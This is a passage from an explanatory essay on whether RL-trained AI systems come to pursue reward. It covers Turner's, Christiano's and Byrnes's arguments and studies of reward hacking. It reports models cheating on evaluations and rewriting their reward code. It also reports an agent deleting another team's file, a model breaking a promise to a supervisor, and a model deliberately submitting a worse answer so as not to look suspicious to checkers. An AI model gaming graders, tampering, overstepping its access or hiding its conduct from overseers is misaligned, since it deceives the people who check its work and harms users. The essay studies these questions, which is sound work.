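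Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to its user wanting a charged battery and wanting only a high reading. It reaches for the contact in the gauge, and the user presses a stop button. The robot assigns this press a probability of 0.9 if the user wants a charged battery and 0.2 if the user wants only a high reading. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the user wants a charged battery rises from 0.5 to about 0.82.

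The robot gains nothing by cutting the wire to the stop button. The button would then do nothing whatever the user wants, so the robot would learn nothing from its silence and the probability would stay at 0.5. Everitt and colleagues reach the same conclusion more generally. Under assumptions like those for the previous remedy, such an agent has a motive to influence the user's feedback only to make it more informative. In their grid world, the agent goes straight to the user, learns that diamonds are the objective and then collects them.

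This protection depends on the robot correctly relating the user's behaviour to the user's wishes. Suppose the wire comes loose and the robot doesn't notice. It takes silence as approval, and the same probabilities make it about 89% confident that only the reading matters. More silence raises its confidence further. The robot can't discover this error by checking its estimates against the user's true objective, because it never observes that objective. Its designer has to supply the link between wishes and behaviour, for instance by assuming that people mostly act sensibly to get what they want. That assumption doesn't help the robot interpret feedback that it has itself distorted.

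Such an agent may also ignore a correction that it judges to be a mistake, which is good if the user really has slipped but dangerous if the agent's model of the user is wrong. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent with a motive to gather information might also interrogate its user by force. They discuss an alternative in which the agent works out what its user would have asked for if the agent had followed some fixed, harmless policy, and then pursues that. They also suggest letting the user replace the whole learning process if it starts to go wrong, and building the agent so that it has no motive to prevent this.

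Treating reward as evidence also doesn't avoid the limits on what a reward can express. As Skalse and Abate note, most methods for learning what people want assume that a single Markov reward can describe it. If the user wants a light on in exactly one of two rooms, and the robot considers only rewards that depend on the present room and action, all of its hypotheses are false, but more evidence will still make it confident in one of them.

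## What AI systems trained by reinforcement come to pursue

A reward guides the training of an AI system, but the resulting policy can earn the reward without aiming at it, because of how the reward changes the policy at each step.

### The policy-gradient update

Many AI systems, including language models, learn from reward by some form of *policy gradient*. The policy is a neural network that gives the probability $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers. After the system acts and earns a reward $r$, the training program changes these numbers:

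$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,r\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

The last factor is the direction that makes the action just taken more probable, $\alpha$ is a step size, and the reward sets how far to move in that direction. A large reward makes the action much more probable in that situation, a reward of zero changes nothing, and a negative reward makes the action less probable. This is much like Thorndike's law of effect, with a number in place of satisfaction.

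For example, a program might choose between pressing a lever and grooming, using a single adjustable number, $h$. It presses with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-h})$, so if $h$ starts at 0, it presses half the time. After a press, the update adds $\alpha$ times the reward times $1-p$ to $h$, and at the start $1-p$ is 0.5. With $\alpha=1$, a reward of 1 raises $h$ to 0.5 and the probability of pressing to 62%, while a reward of 3 raises $h$ to 1.5 and the probability to 82%.

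If grooming also earned a reward of 1, a program that happened to groom would become more likely to groom again, even though pressing earns a reward of 3. Most systems avoid this by subtracting a baseline, such as the average reward, from each reward. With a baseline of 2, grooming counts as −1 and becomes less likely.

Nothing in this calculation requires the program to represent reward. The policy takes in a situation and puts out an action. The reward goes to the training program, which uses it only to adjust $h$. If a designer switched the reward off after training, the program would keep pressing.

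The same update can also be read as a step toward higher expected reward. If pressing earns 1 and grooming earns nothing, the expected reward is $p$, which at the start rises by 0.25 for each unit of $h$. The average update is also 0.25, because half the time the program presses and $h$ goes up by 0.5, and half the time it grooms and $h$ stays the same. On average, then, policy gradients change a system in the direction that increases its expected reward. Much of the disagreement about what trained systems pursue is between people who focus on single updates and people who focus on where many updates eventually lead.

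### Turner's argument

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner considers individual training updates. He argues that people who describe a trained agent as trying to maximise reward have confused what shapes the agent with what it wants.

Turner gives the example of a robot that learns to put rubbish in a bin. A person presses a button to reward it each time it succeeds. When the reward arrives, the robot's network is probably processing the sight of the rubbish and the movement of its arm, so the update strengthens the robot's tendency to act on those things. The update would strengthen thoughts about reward only if the robot was already acting on them. Turner compares this to a robot that works in a blue room. The robot sees blue walls at every success, but nobody expects it to end up wanting them, and he asks why anyone should expect it to end up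 wanting reward.

If the robot later works out what the button does, it has a reason, given its present aims, to leave the button alone. Pressing it wouldn't put any rubbish away, and the update that followed would make the robot care more about the button and less about rubbish. Turner makes an exception for a robot that hits the button by accident early in training, and advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee what pressing it would do.

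Theorems prove that some learning algorithms must find the policy with the most reward. Turner replies that these theorems assume far more exploration than any real agent could survive. If a drug on the other side of the world gave an enormous reward, an algorithm that met the assumptions would eventually send the agent there to take it. Real people can decline to try the drug, and so never learn to want it.

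Turner calls an agent a *reward optimiser* if it reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. The robot would be one if it pressed the button and left the rubbish on the floor. He expected capable agents to have some desire for reward, but only as a minor motive.

He has narrowed the essay since publishing it. He no longer says that reward always strengthens whatever computations came before it, because this isn't true of policy gradients in general. He has also added that the essay is about policy gradient methods that don't use a model of the world. Within those limits, he is right that reward doesn't become a system's goal by definition. Whether it becomes the goal in practice depends on what else training could produce.

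### Keys and chests

Experiments with small networks support Turner's view that a system can come to pursue something that is only correlated with reward. Besides the CoinRun test, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a maze with keys and chests. Opening a chest earned a reward and used up a key, but collecting a key earned no reward by itself. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting.

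The researchers then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It usually collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, even though the surplus keys were useless and collecting them delayed its rewards. Keys had become something like a secondary reinforcer, which the agent pursued even when it didn't need any more of them.

This agent started without any knowledge of the world and could not think about reward itself. Its behaviour is therefore weak evidence about a system that knows what reward is and how people assign it.

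### Replies from planning and selection

Some reinforcement learning systems choose actions by predicting how much reward each plan would bring. Suppose a robot of this kind predicts a reward of 1 for binning the rubbish and 10 for pressing a button. It will press the button, even if it has never done so before. By contrast, a pure policy-gradient system that has never pressed the button has no experience of pressing it for an update to reinforce. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer Gwern's argument that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

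How well this reply works depends on where the predictions come from. A chess program can work out from the rules who would win an imagined game, but a robot has to learn from experience which events bring reward. Before it has seen what the button does, it may expect reward only from rubbish in the bin.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI systems from human feedback, raised an objection in a comment on Turner's essay that also applies to policy gradients. He argued that once a system understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to outperform trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should favour the reward-seeking policy over time.

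Imagine 100 programming tasks. In 96 of them, a correct program passes the tests. In the other 4, the tests are faulty, so they reject the correct program and accept a trick. A system that always does the task passes the tests on 96 tasks, while one that always does what the tests reward passes on all 100. Each faulty test therefore pushes training slightly towards doing what the tests reward.

Turner objected that arguments from selection prove too much. Evolution selected for reproductive success, so the same reasoning would predict that people make having descendants their overriding aim, and they don't. And if reward always comes with finishing the task, then selecting for reward is equally selecting for finishing the task. Christiano replied that people are weak evidence because the human brain does much besides searching for policies that get a high reward. He added that a system would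 plausibly learn to value the task instead of the reward only if the two agreed perfectly in practice.

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, thought this was too strong. An agent might learn to value the task from early examples in which task and reward agreed, and then avoid situations that would change what it values. Lukas Finnveden answered that with human feedback there are nearly always small discrepancies between the two, so an agent can almost always get slightly more reward by working out what will please the person giving the feedback. Byrnes agreed that this holds if other things are equal, but they may not be. Training methods often favor certain kinds of network, for instance, and this could outweigh a slightly higher reward.

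Small discrepancies can have a large effect. Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels made the agent much better at pursuing the coin. The agent learned what the designers wanted from those discrepancies. If the discrepancies come from grading mistakes, a system that is just as sensitive to them could learn to follow the grading instead.

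### Systems that already know about reward

Turner had also assumed that an AI would start to think about reward only after training had given it other concerns, such as putting rubbish away. But language models first learn to predict an enormous amount of text, some of it about reinforcement learning, and only then begin training with reward. So they may already be thinking about reward when reward training begins, and an update can strengthen those thoughts.

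Turner later accepted this point and said he had not understood language models well enough in 2022. He now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did then, partly because a model may have been trained on claims that clever AIs always chase reward, and may act accordingly once it regards itself as a clever AI. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning alone won't make a system reliably prefer the reward signal to the task.

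There is now evidence that some models represent the *grader*, the automated process that scores their work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by the AI company Anthropic on its Claude models. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, pushing the network's activity away from its representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and reduced the reward it earned. So the model was using this representation to earn reward, which the reinforcement update alone does not require. The model could still have been using the representation as a guide to what the task demanded.

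### Byrnes's model of learned desires

Byrnes had already described how a planning agent could come to pursue something other than its reward. In his model, from *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, the agent learns how the world works and also learns a value function, which scores each plan it considers. The agent desires whatever this function rates highly. The true reward function is separate, and the agent can't use it to score an imagined plan, so it learns what reward a plan brings only by acting.

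When a reward differs from the prediction, a simple learning rule changes the value of whatever the agent had in mind at the time. The rule has no model of the world, so it may change the value of the wrong thing. The agent then plans to bring about what it now desires, which may not be what earned the reward.

An agent could come to desire the reward signal itself if it happened to be thinking about the signal when a reward arrived. But Byrnes gives two reasons to expect other things to get most of the credit for the reward. Credit may go mainly to thoughts that come slightly before an unexpected reward, and the signal arrives too late for that. Also, the first desire to predict a reward well tends to keep the credit.

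Suppose a child learns that sweets bring a reward of 1, and later, as an adult, reads that sweets cause a certain signal in the brain. Eating a sweet still brings a reward of 1, which the person already predicts, so the error is $1-1=0$ and the learning rule changes nothing. The person now knows about the signal but has gained no desire for it. Psychologists found this effect in conditioning experiments and call it *blocking*.

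Byrnes therefore expects agents to have a weak drive for reward, wanting more of it if nothing else is at stake, rather than a strong drive, wanting only reward. He thinks most people have the weak kind. He doesn't conclude that controlling a robot with a reward button would be safe, because the robot might want to seize the button.

The CoinRun agent shows on a small scale that a learned value function can track something other than the goal that was rewarded. The agent's *actor* chose moves, and its *critic* estimated future reward. The same reward trained both, but Langosco and colleagues found that they had learned different substitutes for the coin. The actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to assign high value to a location.

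More training doesn't necessarily fix this. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes argues that further updates bring an agent's desires closer to the reward function, including its mistakes. If the reward depends on people's approval, for example, the agent may come to value threatening people until they approve. A designer could stop the updates early, but the agent would keep the desires it had at that point, and these might extend to new situations in ways nobody intended. The agent might also stop the updates itself by avoiding experiences that would change its desires.

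Byrnes offers no solution, and he is writing about brain-like AI that nobody has built yet. But his dilemma fits the disagreement between Turner and Christiano quite well, because Turner's robot keeps the desires it acquired early, while Christiano's system has trained long enough to find the grader's mistakes.

### Gaming, tampering and wanting reward

People use "reward hacking" for different kinds of behaviour and can easily read a motive into the term. Suppose a language model has to write a program that sorts lists, and an automatic test scores the program.

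| What the researcher suspects | What the model might do | What evidence would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | Write the answers to the tested lists into the program | The program passes the test but fails on new lists |
| Reward tampering | Edit the test or the code that adds up the score | A log shows changes to the scoring files |
| Valuing reward for itself | Either of these, or an honest solution | The model gives up the task for a higher score, across many tasks, even when the score has no further consequences |

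Researchers can often use ordinary records to tell gaming from tampering. Atinafu and Cohen (2026) built a benchmark in which language model agents train other models and report a test score. The benchmark logs the files that an agent opens and changes, so a researcher can see whether the agent changed how the score is calculated or looked at test data it wasn't supposed to use.

Even so, some cases are hard to classify. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a programming task in which the agent often wrongly assumed that it had been given the answers to the questions. Using answers that seem to be part of the task is an error, but it isn't clearly cheating. METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, also compared two ways of detecting reward hacking. Together they found five cases, but both methods caught only two, so METR warned that it might have missed many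 more.

Records of behaviour provide much less evidence about whether a model pursues reward for its own sake. A model may produce an honest solution because it is pursuing a high score and has learned that honesty earns one. A model's written reasoning isn't decisive either. If a model writes that an action will get a higher reward, the statement may just mean that the action will do the job well. The model may also be repeating training text about AI systems, or pursuing the reward as a means to something else.

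A model that pursues high scores only to keep its developers from changing it should stop once the scores no longer affect its future, while a model that pursues reward for its own sake should continue. A convincing test of what a model pursues would therefore have to separate the score from both the task and the score's consequences.

### Cheating by language models

Researchers at Anthropic looked for reward tampering in a 2024 study, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*. They trained a version of Claude on a series of tasks it could game, at first in mild ways such as flattery, and then gave it access to the code that computed its reward. It rewrote that code in fewer than one in 500 of about 33,000 trials. Turner counts this as support for his view, since the model nearly always left its reward alone. The result shows that practice in easier forms of gaming rarely led to tampering, but a model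 that rarely tampers could still care a great deal about reward if it expects tampering to fail or get it into trouble.

Learning to game some tasks can change how a model behaves on others. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that models trained on minor cheating also cheat in other settings. A 2025 Anthropic study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues found that models which learned to exploit their training tasks could become misaligned more broadly. Højmark and colleagues suggest this happens because the model learns to treat the grader's approval as separate from doing the task properly.

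Developers can partly prevent the spread by telling the model during training that exploiting the task is acceptable, a method called *inoculation prompting*. The model may perform the same trick for the same reward, but the trick no longer goes against what the developers asked for. This suggests that what a model learns from a reward depends on how it understands the rewarded action. A designer therefore can't work out a model's goals from a list of its actions and rewards.

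Cheating by AI models is still common in 2026. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. The news site CyberScoop reports that a model's tendency to cheat was unrelated to how capable it was, and that the researchers attributed the tendency to how developers train and align their models. When users challenged models about breaking the rules, the models said less than half the time that this was wrong.

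*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts to see whether instructions could stop them from cheating. With no instruction about cheating, the models cheated in 33.0% of runs, for instance by searching the internet for a published solution. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure, reduced this to 8.5%. However, four models cheated more when told not to, and some of the remaining cheating shifted from web searches to probing the test's infrastructure.

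The drop shows that most of this cheating wasn't a fixed habit, but not that the models' goal was to follow the instruction. The strictest prompt also included a threat to take away the pass, so a model whose only goal was to pass would have had as much reason to stop cheating as one whose goal was to obey.

The models also differ greatly in how often they cheat. The security company Gray Swan measures this on ordinary tasks, averaging over 25 scenarios. In December 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gave a rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models scored 8.0% and 18.6%. The highest rate in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) is 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

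In these rates, Gray Swan counts as misconduct tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In Faisal's example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. That agent may have had no interest in its score and only wanted to finish the job, but been careless about how it did so.

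A low rate of cheating is good for users, but it is hard to interpret as evidence about goals. GPT-6.2 Astra may cheat so rarely because it cares about doing what users want, or because it learned in training that graders catch cheating. Both explanations predict the same behaviour as long as the model expects someone to check.

One incident suggests that a model may pursue something other than the score. According to Højmark and colleagues, a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model gave up some of its score to avoid being caught, which could have been to protect its reward in the long run or for some other purpose.

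### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Asking a model to choose between its users and its grader is unreliable, because a capable model may recognise the question as a test. In one transcript from Højmark and colleagues, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that answer. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what models believed before testing them. This resembles devaluing a rat's food, except that the researchers change which behaviour the model expects to be rewarded.

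Two copies of the same model learned from thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. The documents described only these preferences, not how any AI had behaved, so the models had no behaviour to imitate.

The experiment needs the grader and the leadership to want opposite things, so that the model has to choose between them. In earlier trials, the team taught models only what a single authority preferred, and the models often inferred that the others would want the same, so a model that followed the grader might have been trying to please its users.

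The team applied the method to two stages in the training of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. These versions had been through reinforcement learning for capabilities but no safety training. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then found that it could finish its programming task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so:

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
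|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before it read any documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as it did after learning that the grader rewards finishing. Most of the gap therefore comes from how honest it became when it believed that the grader rewards honesty. This version might have done well on an ordinary honesty test if it thought the test rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model had to falsify a report to succeed, produced a similar pattern.

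The team found the same trend with harmless style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Across four stages of o3's training and 14 programming tests, the model increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference over that of users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. When two of those other authorities conflicted, its choices changed comparatively little during training, so the trend can't be explained by later versions getting better at absorbing documents about what people want alone.

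Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on models whose aims they knew. They trained three copies of an open OpenAI model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership, and the method mostly identified the right aim. The copy trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests, perhaps because the original model already did. Another version, which Redwood Research had trained on tasks it learned to cheat at, was far more responsive to the grader than the unmodified model. The average gap in its choice between two styles of code was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

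This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to what it predicts the grader will reward. However, the evidence that this responsiveness rises during training comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. Training on the documents also changes the model slightly, so it may not behave exactly like the original.

The experiments aren't quite Turner's test, because breaking the promise both finished the programming task and pleased the grader, and quotation marks don't affect whether a program works. In one transcript that comes closer, a user asked for an odd number, but accompanying data showed that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model gave an even number. The researchers chose this transcript because it was striking, so it shows only that such behaviour occurs. In their wider set of similar tests, the early and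 late versions of o3 both acted to please the grader in roughly 40% of cases.

Højmark and colleagues deliberately define reward-seeking broadly enough to include a model that seeks the grader's approval as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to itself. Even a model that kept following the grader after its scores no longer had any consequences might be doing so out of habit, like an overtrained rat, rather than because it wanted approval for its own sake.
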